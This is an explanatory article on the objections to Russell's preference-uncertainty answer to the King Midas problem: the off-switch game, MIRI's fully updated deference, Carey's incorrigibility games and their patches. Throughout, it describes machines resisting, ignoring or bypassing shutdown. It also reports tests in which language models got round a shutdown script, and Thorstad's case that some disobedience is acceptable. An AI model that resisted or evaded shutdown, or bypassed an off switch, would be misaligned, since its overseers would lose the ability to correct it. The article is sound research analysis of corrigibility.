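# Alignment researchers' objections to preference uncertainty as a remedy for the King Midas problem

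## Russell's remedy of a machine unsure what people want

The King Midas problem arises when a machine does exactly what its objective specifies, but the result is not what people wanted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named it after the myth in which Midas wishes that everything he touches will turn to gold. His food, drink and family turn to gold too, and he starves. Russell uses the story to describe how engineers build artificial intelligence (AI). They give a machine an objective, which it pursues with great skill, and the objective turns out to have left something out. His remedy is a machine that serves human preferences while remaining unsure what they are. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have raised three main objections, some of which Russell raises himself.

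Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, reports how Russell imagines a better machine responding to the king's wish. The robot asks, "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" and then offers to turn things to gold one at a time, whenever the king points at something and says a magic word. Russell treats a request as evidence, sometimes poor evidence, of what someone wants.

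### The case against fixed objectives

Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it, is a mistake. The objective is easy to state in Go, but there is very little chance that anyone can state human objectives completely and correctly in the real world. A machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to defend it against the people who got it wrong. For example, a robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off.

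The argument assumes only a highly competent machine and people who state their preferences imperfectly. The machine need not be conscious or malicious. Greater competence makes the outcome worse because a stronger optimiser is better at reaching outcomes that the objective failed to rule out. Russell writes on a lecture slide, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" He claims that under his alternative, better AI gives better outcomes.

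That alternative rests on three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes, ultimately, from human behaviour.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A machine of the standard kind has one such function. Under the second principle, Russell's machine instead has preference uncertainty, which means it holds a probability distribution over many possible human utility functions. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it holds before observing anything, and revises them as evidence comes in. Nearly anything people do can count as evidence, including commands, permissions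 and inaction.

A machine that is uncertain about its objective but can never learn more about it may as well average over the candidates and pursue the average, so it behaves exactly like a machine with a fixed objective. Russell suspects that this equivalence is one reason why AI researchers neglected uncertainty about the goal, even though they had long accepted uncertainty about the state of the world. The equivalence fails when people can supply further evidence while the machine is running, because the machine can then do better by waiting or asking.

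The formal setting for this is the assistance game, earlier called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game between a human and a robot who share the human's payoff, which only the human knows. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the technique of inferring what someone wants from what they do. IRL involves only observing the person, while an assistance game also gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask questions. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell gives the example of a household robot learning to make coffee. Its owner might show it where the spare coffee is, and it might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

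The shared payoff also deals with a known weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine can raise its score by manipulating whoever gives the reward. In an assistance game, the human's signal is only evidence about the payoff, so tampering with it destroys information and doesn't benefit the machine.

### The off-switch game

The test of Russell's remedy is whether people can stop the machine. Alignment researchers call the general property corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets four conditions for it. A corrigible system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report that they have. It must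 preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

For the narrower case of a shutdown button, they listed five requirements, which Nayebi (2026) still starts from, and they knew of no design that met all five. They already doubted that uncertainty about the utility function would be enough. This doubt was an early form of MIRI's objection that the machine stops deferring once it has learned enough.

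A year later, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues published a more hopeful result in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which reduces the question to a single round. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. The human can judge $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which counts as zero; or defer, which means proposing the action and accepting the human's decision, even if that is to switch the robot off.

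| Robot's move | Payoff if the human approves | Payoff if the human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | $U$ | 0 |

Suppose that the human is rational, in the sense that she lets the action through exactly when $U$ is at least zero. Deferring then pays $U$ when the action is good and zero when it is bad. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which deferring beats the better of the other two moves. The theorem states that

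$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\} \geq 0.$$

By switching itself off, the robot would forgo an expected benefit of $E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0)$, and by acting at once it would risk an expected harm of $E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)$. Deferring keeps the benefit and avoids the harm, so its advantage over the better alternative, $\Delta$, is the smaller of these two amounts. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. In that case $\Delta$ is strictly positive and deferring is the only best move, even for a robot that is highly confident in its plan.

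Russell's book illustrates the point with a hotel booking, an example worked through in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025). A digital assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. As far as the assistant knows, the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth the average, 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, she approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking. The formula gives the same gain, the smaller of the expected benefit (18) and the expected harm (0.4 × 20 = 8).

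This argument rests on the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility, and who is certain to update correctly on what it learns, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Evidence is worth having when it might change the choice. The user's answer reveals whether $U$ is above or below zero, which is all the assistant needs to know to decide whether to book. In the hotel case, that answer is worth 8 to the assistant.

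This works only if the human's decision depends on $U$. If the switch went off at random, the robot could never do better by waiting than by taking the better of its other two moves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Soares's group, who tried to adjust a utility function so that the button would make no difference to the machine. That yields indifference at best, whereas an uncertain robot facing a sensible human has a positive reason to keep its switch working.

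Russell draws broad conclusions from this simple model. He presents the standard model as an extreme special case of his own, fit only for tasks where people can state the relevant objectives completely and correctly. He also reports that in assistance games, under certain assumptions about the prior, the robot's help has non-negative value to the human, and a robot that does not know how people value some feature of the world will tend to leave it alone. Russell argues that without uncertainty about objectives, nobody could prove that a machine will benefit people no matter how intelligent it becomes.

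### Limits the authors state

The off-switch paper, which Russell co-wrote, makes a more guarded claim, that the gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that its action is good. Neth changes the hotel example so that the value of booking runs from −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5. If the robot is fully certain, the gain is zero because it has nothing to learn from the human's decision. Any chance that she will wrongly stop a good action is then enough to make it act alone.

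Human error can make the gain negative for an uncertain robot too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. Her probability of approving the action is $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a $\beta$ near zero describes a rational person and a very large $\beta$ someone who presses the switch at random. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

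$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how steeply her approval rises with the value of the action, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is very uncertain and her approval responds strongly to the action's value. If it is confident and she is erratic, it does better by ignoring her. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of it, so showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

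How much user error the argument can tolerate depends on the spread of the robot's beliefs. In Neth's version of the hotel example, booking without asking becomes the better choice once the user's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. With Russell's original figures, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 31%. Neth points out that Good's theorem still holds in both cases, because learning from an answer is different from deferring to it. The robot would still benefit from hearing an unreliable answer, and any loss comes from committing to obey it.

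Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, since a robot with no idea what people want cannot tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty gives the robot more incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

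In the model, the robot also learns about $U$ only from the human's decision at the switch. "The Off-Switch Game" concedes that a robot with other sources of information might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself. The paper leaves the case where the robot's model is wrong to later work. Carey bases his objection on that case, arguing that a faulty model removes the robot's reason to obey.

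### Can anyone build such a machine?

The theorem concerns a robot whose designers can write its objective into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objects that nobody knows how to do this with the systems that companies now train. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays his exchange with Russell. To make a modern AI system, engineers start with a neural network that behaves more or less at random and adjust it towards whatever scores well. That process has no obvious place for an instruction to maximise a utility function hidden in someone's head. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could give such a system even a far simpler aim, such as making staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise.

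Russell answered that this is true only of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Rule-based programs with explicit goals have existed for decades, and AlphaZero, a superhuman Go and chess program, combines a trained network with an old-fashioned search tree. Yudkowsky granted the point for precisely defined goals in a precisely defined artificial environment. He doubted that a system built this way would keep pursuing its goal as it scaled up to general intelligence, and he saw no way to give it a goal about actual paperclips instead of a webcam's image of paperclips.

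Russell also has practical reasons for optimism. Machines could learn from the vast written and filmed record of people doing things and other people reacting. Companies have a commercial motive too, since one household robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would destroy the industry. And in 2022 he predicted that within a decade AI would move back from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems built on logic and probability. That has not happened yet, and *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, still describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning and human feedback as the dominant way to make a general AI assistant.

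The same paper answers much of Yudkowsky's first complaint, because it trains a neural network to play a fairly large assistance game. Earlier games were tiny. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor from the computation needed to solve them, but researchers kept using fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues set their game in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The human can see a blueprint of a house, but the assistant cannot. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block.

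A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, placing or breaking a block usually lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its network estimates which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and an AlphaZero-style tree search uses those estimates to plan. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the human expert. When it built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

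The method depends on a good model of the human. Simulated builders that chose nearly optimal moves predicted real players badly, and the best model combined planning with imitation of five recorded people. The goals are also crisp in Yudkowsky's sense, since each goal is a grid of blocks and the simulator can score every move against it. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose using written task descriptions as the hidden goals, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant has completed the task. The judge's verdict would then stand in for the person's preferences, so a blind spot in the judge would reintroduce the Midas problem through the scoring. Players can move, wait, and place or break blocks, but the game has no off switch, so deference to a shutdown command remains untested in this setting.

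## MIRI's objection that the machine stops deferring once it has learned enough

Russell's machine defers because the person at the switch knows something that it does not. MIRI objects that once the machine has gathered all the evidence it can about what people want, their decision to switch it off gives it no new information, so it no longer has a reason to accept that decision. MIRI named this the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference site where MIRI researchers set out their ideas, makes the stronger claim that a machine that can foresee this will resist shutdown from the start, while it is still uncertain.

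### Five options and a sixth

Arbital's example is a machine with three candidate utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, which gives each a one-in-three chance of being right. No single outcome comes close to the best possible score on all three. The machine also expects people's behaviour to depend on which function is right. If $U_2$ is right, people left to themselves will pursue something that scores fairly well on $U_2$, and the same goes for the other two.

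The machine leans towards $U_1$ and starts optimising it. Then it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and now gives $U_2$ and $U_3$ a probability of one half each. It could carry on with $U_1$ regardless, switch to $U_2$, switch to $U_3$, optimise the average of those two, or shut down and leave matters to people. Shutdown beats the compromise when

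$$0.5\,U_2(u_\Delta) + 0.5\,U_3(u_\Delta) \;<\; 0.5\,U_2(v_2) + 0.5\,U_3(v_3).$$

Here $u_\Delta$ is the outcome the machine would reach by optimising the average, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the outcomes people would reach if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. People can be much worse optimisers than the machine and still score higher in this comparison, because they optimise the right utility function while the machine has to optimise the average.

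Suppose, as an invented example, that the machine could score at most 1 on each candidate function if it knew that function was right, and that whatever serves one candidate is useless for the others.

| Option | Expected score (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Carry on with $U_1$ | 0 |
| Switch to $U_2$ | 0.5 |
| Switch to $U_3$ | 0.5 |
| Optimise the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 0.5 |
| Shut down and let people take over | 0.7 |
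| Stay on, learn which function is right, then optimise it | 0.95 |

Russell is right about the first five rows, and a wider prior strengthens his case. If there were a hundred equally likely candidates with no overlap, the best compromise would score 0.01, so shutdown would be the better choice even if people scored only 0.02.

MIRI adds another option, in which the machine avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as it can about what people want, and then optimises for whatever the evidence supports. It loses a little to delay and error, but it no longer has to hedge, and people lose their one advantage, which was knowing more than the machine about their own preferences. Giving the machine more candidate preferences to consider doesn't help if the evidence can still pick out the right one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded that other sources of information might remove the machine's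 reason to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a recent paper on human override, calls deference "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration", meaning that it depends on where else the machine can learn and on whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

This problem arises before the machine has finished learning. When the programmers try to shut it down, it already expects 0.95 from staying on and 0.7 from shutting down. Arbital generalizes the point. Let $T$ be the utility function the machine would hold after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably obtain. If its programmers can predict that it will end up pursuing $T$ without regard to them, a sufficiently intelligent machine can predict this too. A consistent reasoner acts now on a conclusion it knows it will reach, so the machine resists shutdown about as much as one with $T$ built in. It also has a reason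 to stop anyone from editing its prior, since a different prior would lead it to a different utility function.

### Hiding the answer

Designers probably can't fix this by preventing the machine from learning which function is right. The machine defers only if it believes that people behave differently depending on which function is right, and in that case it can find out by watching them. If the designers instead make it believe that people would do much the same thing whether $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right, shutdown remains attractive only if that behaviour serves both functions fairly well. A more capable machine could then probably find a compromise that serves both even better, and it would prefer that compromise to shutdown.

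Some uncertainty might have nothing to do with human behaviour, so that no observation could ever resolve it. Such uncertainty gives the machine no reason to consult anyone. Once it judges that it has nothing more to learn, it pursues the average that Russell described,

$$U_\Delta = \sum_i P(i)\,U_i,$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability it still gives to candidate $i$. If it ends up 60% confident in $U_2$ and 40% confident in $U_3$, its objective is now $0.6\,U_2 + 0.4\,U_3$. A machine can be fully updated and still far from certain.

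Ideally, according to Arbital, the machine would share its programmers' reason for stopping it, which is that its conclusions will be worse than theirs even after it has weighed all the evidence. But seeing people approach the button is itself evidence, and once the machine has taken it into account, it has no reason to distrust the result. Arbital compares the belief the machine would need to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever he chooses will turn out to be wrong. A corrigible machine would have to think the same of every conclusion about its goal except the conclusion that it should shut down. Arbital offers this as a research lead and leaves open whether any decision theory can make it work.

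### Formal models of the loss of deference

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, studied how a robot's obedience changes as it learns. In each round of their game, a person who knows her own preferences gives an order, which is sometimes the wrong one, and the robot infers her preferences from her orders. They proved that if the robot's estimate of her preferences converges on the truth, the chance that it obeys converges on the chance that her order is the best one available. In their simulations, obedience fell over time until the robot obeyed only when her order was right.

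The person's mistakes matter here as much as the robot's learning. Milli and colleagues also proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise shows that, in its model, a robot facing a rational person never disables its off switch, whereas a robot facing a fallible person leaves the switch alone only if it is still uncertain about her preferences. So a machine that has learned everything resists only if it also expects people to do worse than it would, judged by its own objective.

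The original off-switch game ends after one round, so it leaves out the main benefit of staying on, which is the chance to earn points later. In 2022 Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave considered a version with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot knows neither value. It proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. It learns that this action is bad but nothing about the other. Shutting down yields zero, while staying on lets it propose the other action in the next round and, if the person approves, collect up to 99 points. Even if the robot put the chance of approval at one in ten, staying on would be worth an expected 9.9 points, so it ignores the order.

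Freedman and Gleave repaired this by giving the person another reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but keeps the robot running. A rational person will say "wait" if any other action is worth trying. If she orders a shutdown instead, no other action is worth trying, so the robot loses nothing by complying. The repair fails if the robot knows that she sometimes orders a shutdown by mistake. It also assumes that answering questions takes none of her time. If it does take time, the best robot will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave were somewhat reassured that when their robots disobeyed, they mostly paused or sought more information, and were unlikely to go ahead with the plan the person had rejected.

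The "wait" reply clears up an ambiguous order, but it doesn't help in the case that worries MIRI, where the machine understands that people want it switched off and expects to achieve its own target better than they would.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again including Russell, came closer to MIRI's case. They dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows, so each player sees only part of the situation, but the human is still rational and both still share one payoff. They proved that there is a best joint strategy in which the machine never defers if it knows everything the human knows, or if the human can tell it everything she has observed. The machine doesn't need to be omniscient for this, as long as it has nothing left to learn from her.

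Their file-deletion game shows that a machine may do better by acting alone even when the user knows something it doesn't. A user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has code for the job, equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the machine knows which. Not running the code yields zero, and the payoffs from running it are as follows.

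| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2, so the pair earns 1 on average. They do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields +1 on average. When the machine asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she agrees only on version 2.0, and modern code yields 2.5 on average. The pair now earns 7/4 on average, and no other strategy does as well. However, the machine sometimes runs code she would have stopped had she known everything.

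If the machine could tell her which code it had, it could always defer and the pair would earn 2. A partial fix can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three operating-system versions, Garber and colleagues gave the user more exact knowledge of her own system, and the best strategy changed from always asking to asking only about one type of code. They argue that this can matter even though these strategies maximise the human's payoff by definition, because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about.

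### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this objection in the 2022 exchange. Astral Codex Ten had illustrated MIRI's argument with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers try to switch it off, pointing out that it doesn't yet know the colour. It asks them, learns that the answer is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

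Russell replied that MIRI's extra option, "do nothing, keep observing", is just another action and that the off-switch theorem covers it. If observing might do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line, the machine can't be sure that people will allow it, so it should ask. He saw no problem with observing that is guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky was more concerned with what the machine does after observing. He argued that it will stop exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain, and that it will defend itself while still observing so that it can act later.

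Yudkowsky has the stronger case here, because the option MIRI describes includes refusing an order and later acting on the result. Russell's theorem implies that the machine should submit that whole plan for approval, but only when the machine and the person giving approval share the same payoff. If their targets differ, her veto makes the machine do worse by its own target and may give it no information it can use.

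Russell's main reply was that the machine's target should not differ from what people want, because the machine starts from a weak prior and gradually converges on their preferences, acting cautiously and asking permission as it learns. To become certain of something terrible, it would have to start with a prior that gives zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe tiled with paperclips in one of three colours. In his view, that only repeats the familiar point that a machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky answered that the problem is not limited to silly priors. He expects that if a machine used any rule that anyone now knows how to state, and updated until gathering more evidence was no longer worthwhile, the average of its remaining candidate objectives would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy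 everything people care about. He did not prove this, but Russell did not produce a prior that avoids the problem.

They also disagreed about small errors. Astral Codex Ten had suggested that MIRI's argument applies even if the machine's utility function is only 0.1% different from the true one. Russell took this to mean that people would get at least 99.9% of the utility a perfect machine would provide, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He is plainly right if the difference is measured by how much utility people lose. But a utility function can describe people's preferences almost correctly and still lead to terrible results, because, as Russell himself says of fixed objectives, a strong optimiser will sacrifice whatever the function leaves out. The exchange doesn't establish which kind of small error a learning machine would make.

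Russell also rejected the complaint that he had merely moved the problem from writing down preferences to writing down a rule for learning them. Someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number still makes progress by writing an algorithm that computes it. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than human preferences, and that looking for one is progress. But although nobody would need to switch off a machine with a perfect rule, a machine whose rule was missing one line would prevent anyone from adding it.

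### Whether a better prior is enough

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov defended preference uncertainty along similar lines to Russell. MIRI's three candidates leave out the true human utility function, so the machine gives it zero probability. If the true function were included, a machine that refused to shut down would either be right that refusing leaves people better off, in which case the order was a mistake, or have a false belief. Vendrov concluded that fully updated deference is a combination of two other problems rather than a separate one. The first is a bad prior, and the second is the competitive disadvantage of keeping a machine's beliefs accurate when developers may select for machines that get things done. A prior that leaves nothing out is easy to describe in the abstract, since one can give every possible computer program some probability, but Vendrov accepted that reasoning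 with it might be intractable.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with much of this but thought it missed why the objection matters. Many researchers doubt that anyone will find a learning procedure that reaches the right answer even with unlimited data, and they hoped that a correctable machine would let them manage without one. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty doesn't make this possible, so a reply that assumes a good prior assumes what they doubt anyone will find.

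Christiano saw a more modest use for the approach. He understood Russell to believe that inferring human goals may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so the best available prior would always be good enough for the machines that existed at the time. Christiano found this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap, or if AI systems did much of the cognitive science. Vendrov agreed that a stopgap would be valuable because it would buy time.

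The two sides disagree about whether a machine can end up with a wrong picture of human preferences that no evidence corrects. Astral Codex Ten identified this as the crux and declined to settle it. Bayesian updating allows it to happen. Evidence multiplies the probability of each candidate preference function, so a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero. And if two candidates predict the same behaviour in every situation the machine can observe, the odds between them always stay where the prior set them. Vendrov's condition that the true function must have some probability rules out the first problem but not the second. Carey's objection begins with another problem, which is that the machine can misread the evidence because it has the wrong idea of how people's choices reflect their preferences.

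Neth suspects that the right prior is as hard to specify as the right reward function, so designers would still face the difficulty that preference uncertainty was supposed to remove. He also questions Russell and MIRI's shared premise that the machine will value learning. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Even one that maximises expected utility can have reason to refuse free evidence if it isn't certain of updating correctly, and exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Such a machine might pass up MIRI's option of staying on to learn. But it might equally decline to ask people anything, so this doesn't rescue Russell's argument.

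### Whether people want unconditional obedience

In its objection, MIRI treats refusing a shutdown order as a failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that whether refusal is a failure depends on the circumstances. If the worry is human extinction, the machine needs to obey when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, but disobeying may be acceptable in other cases.

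Thorstad also thinks an order to stop would change what the machine prefers. A dog may prefer to eat something revolting it finds on a walk, yet prefer to drop it once its owner says so. Similarly, an urgent request from a human is strong evidence that carrying on risks disaster, so a machine that cares about human preferences should then favour shutdown. To resist anyway, it would have to be badly confused about those preferences or largely indifferent to them. Thorstad says that people who expect such resistance need to argue for it, since "will not always do what we want" is a much weaker claim than "will cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning".

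MIRI's machine does treat the approach to the button as evidence, which is why it abandons $U_1$. Whether it then stops depends on whether the disaster people fear also scores badly under the remaining candidates, and in the paperclip story the disaster doesn't. Thorstad's argument puts the burden on MIRI to show that real machines would learn goals that bad, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't.

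The evidence he reviews comes from language models, which were not built to play assistance games. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. A clear request made a large difference in these tests, although nothing serious was at stake.

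Guaranteed compliance can also make a machine less useful, which Thorstad calls a safety tax. His example is a design by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. In a simple game with two coins to collect, an agent has two moves, and pressing a button gives it three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. Cullen's agent chooses at random, pressing the button about half the time, and would still do so if the extra moves were worth a thousand times as much. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a machine can have either without the other.

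Milli and colleagues argue that a robot with a perfect model of a fallible person can always serve her better by sometimes disobeying. But its model of her will almost certainly be wrong, so they want it to err on the side of obedience for now.

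## Carey's objection that a faulty model removes the reason to obey

MIRI's objection concerns a machine that has nothing useful left to learn. A machine that is still uncertain can also lose its reason to defer, if its designers made a mistake in a part of the model that it takes for granted. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018), written with MIRI's support as a reply to the off-switch theorem, shows this with a series of small games. For each game, Carey asks whether the person can give orders in a way that makes the machine worth having.

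### A sign error

In Carey's first game, the machine chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth $2-52\theta$. The person knows $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the machine doesn't. She recommends a route, and the machine treats her recommendation as evidence about $\theta$, assuming she is right more than 99% of the time. If nothing has gone wrong, she recommends the risky route when $\theta$ is 0 and the safe one when it is 1. The machine follows her advice, and the chosen route is worth 1.5 on average.

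Carey then supposes there is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign in the machine's reward function, making it $2+52\theta$. The machine's model doesn't include the possibility of such an error.

| | Safe route | Risky route, $\theta=0$ | Risky route, $\theta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | −50 |
| Reward according to the faulty function | 1 | 2 | 54 |

According to the faulty function, the risky route is better for either value of $\theta$. Even if the machine is completely unsure what $\theta$ is, finding out wouldn't change its choice, so it takes the risky route whatever she recommends. In the 5% of games where the function is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, she loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of games can add at most 1.9, and the average is negative under any policy she could adopt. With the best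 possible recommendations, it is −1.05.

Adding an off switch doesn't help. Once the machine has set out on the risky route, she can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty machine compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on. Her order can't make it doubt its reward function, because the machine is uncertain only about $\theta$. Shutdown would be the wrong order under either value of $\theta$, so the machine can only conclude that she has made one of her rare mistakes.

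Carey's objection is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the machine draws correct conclusions from the evidence. Carey argues that this assumption is too strong. Uncertainty protects people only from mistakes about things the machine is uncertain about, so a reliably obedient machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning on that scale is intractable, so designers will use approximations. These would all have to be free of bugs and still let the machine learn whatever turns out to be important. But a shutdown button is supposed to work when designers have failed at this kind of task.

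Carey invented the figures. If the loss had been smaller than 29, the first game would have been worth playing despite the error, but the machine's reason for disobeying doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

### Four patches

The obvious repair is to hard-code the machine to shut down when ordered, as Carey does. The person can then always recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one anyway. A sound machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so this policy is worth 0.9 on average.

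The repair works only while the machine can't avoid the button. Carey next adds a path that leads to the same payoff but bypasses the point where the human can press the button. The faulty machine takes this path because its model includes the human sometimes pressing the button by mistake, and it prefers to get its 2 or 54 for certain. The game again has a negative value.

Designers could instead reward the machine for shutting down. If the reward is 100, more than the machine can earn any other way, the faulty machine goes to the button and shuts down. The sound machine does too, so nobody is harmed, but no work gets done and the game is worth zero.

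A subtler reward for shutting down follows the principle of utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. It equals exactly what the machine would have expected to gain by continuing. In Carey's version, designers calculate this reward from the moment the machine reaches the button, so a tiny gain or loss from bypassing the button decides the outcome. If bypassing it lowers the machine's reward by 0.01, the machine goes to the button and lets the human stop it. If bypassing it raises the reward by 0.01, perhaps because the machine can reuse the button's parts or computing power, the machine avoids the button and the human loses 50 whenever $\theta$ is 1.

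Designers could also try to make the machine exactly indifferent to bypassing the button, but then its preferences don't determine whether it does so. If they let the person break the tie, the machine would defer to her wherever it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

Each failure breaks at least one of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button.

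| Design | What goes wrong | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to obey | The faulty machine ignores the order | Shut down when the button is pressed |
| Hard-coded shutdown with a way round | The faulty machine bypasses the button | Don't prevent people from pressing it; create only successors that obey it |
| Reward of 100 for shutting down | Even a sound machine shuts down | Don't seek one's own shutdown |
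| Utility indifference, with a small gain from bypassing | The faulty machine bypasses the button | Don't prevent people from pressing it; create only successors that obey it |

The requirement about successors appears here because Carey also reads the bypass as a machine removing the parts of itself that would shut it down.

### Whether the machine can detect its own faults

A machine that could tell when its model was wrong might go back to plain obedience. Milli and colleagues had already proposed a way to do this. Their robot scores each option by weighting its features, and they found that a robot with missing features is less obedient than it should be. For example, if three options score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features the robot knows about, no set of weights makes the middle option the best. The robot will therefore never comply with a person who orders that option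 for a reason its features leave out. Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient, and it still does better than a blindly obedient one. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

Their test uses a robot that adopts whichever weights best explain its orders so far, without any prior. Such a robot should follow nearly any first order, since some set of weights will usually justify it. The robot begins with a trial period in which it obeys every order and checks whether it would have obeyed that order if it had been the first. If it would have disobeyed too often, it is probably missing features, and it obeys from then on. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

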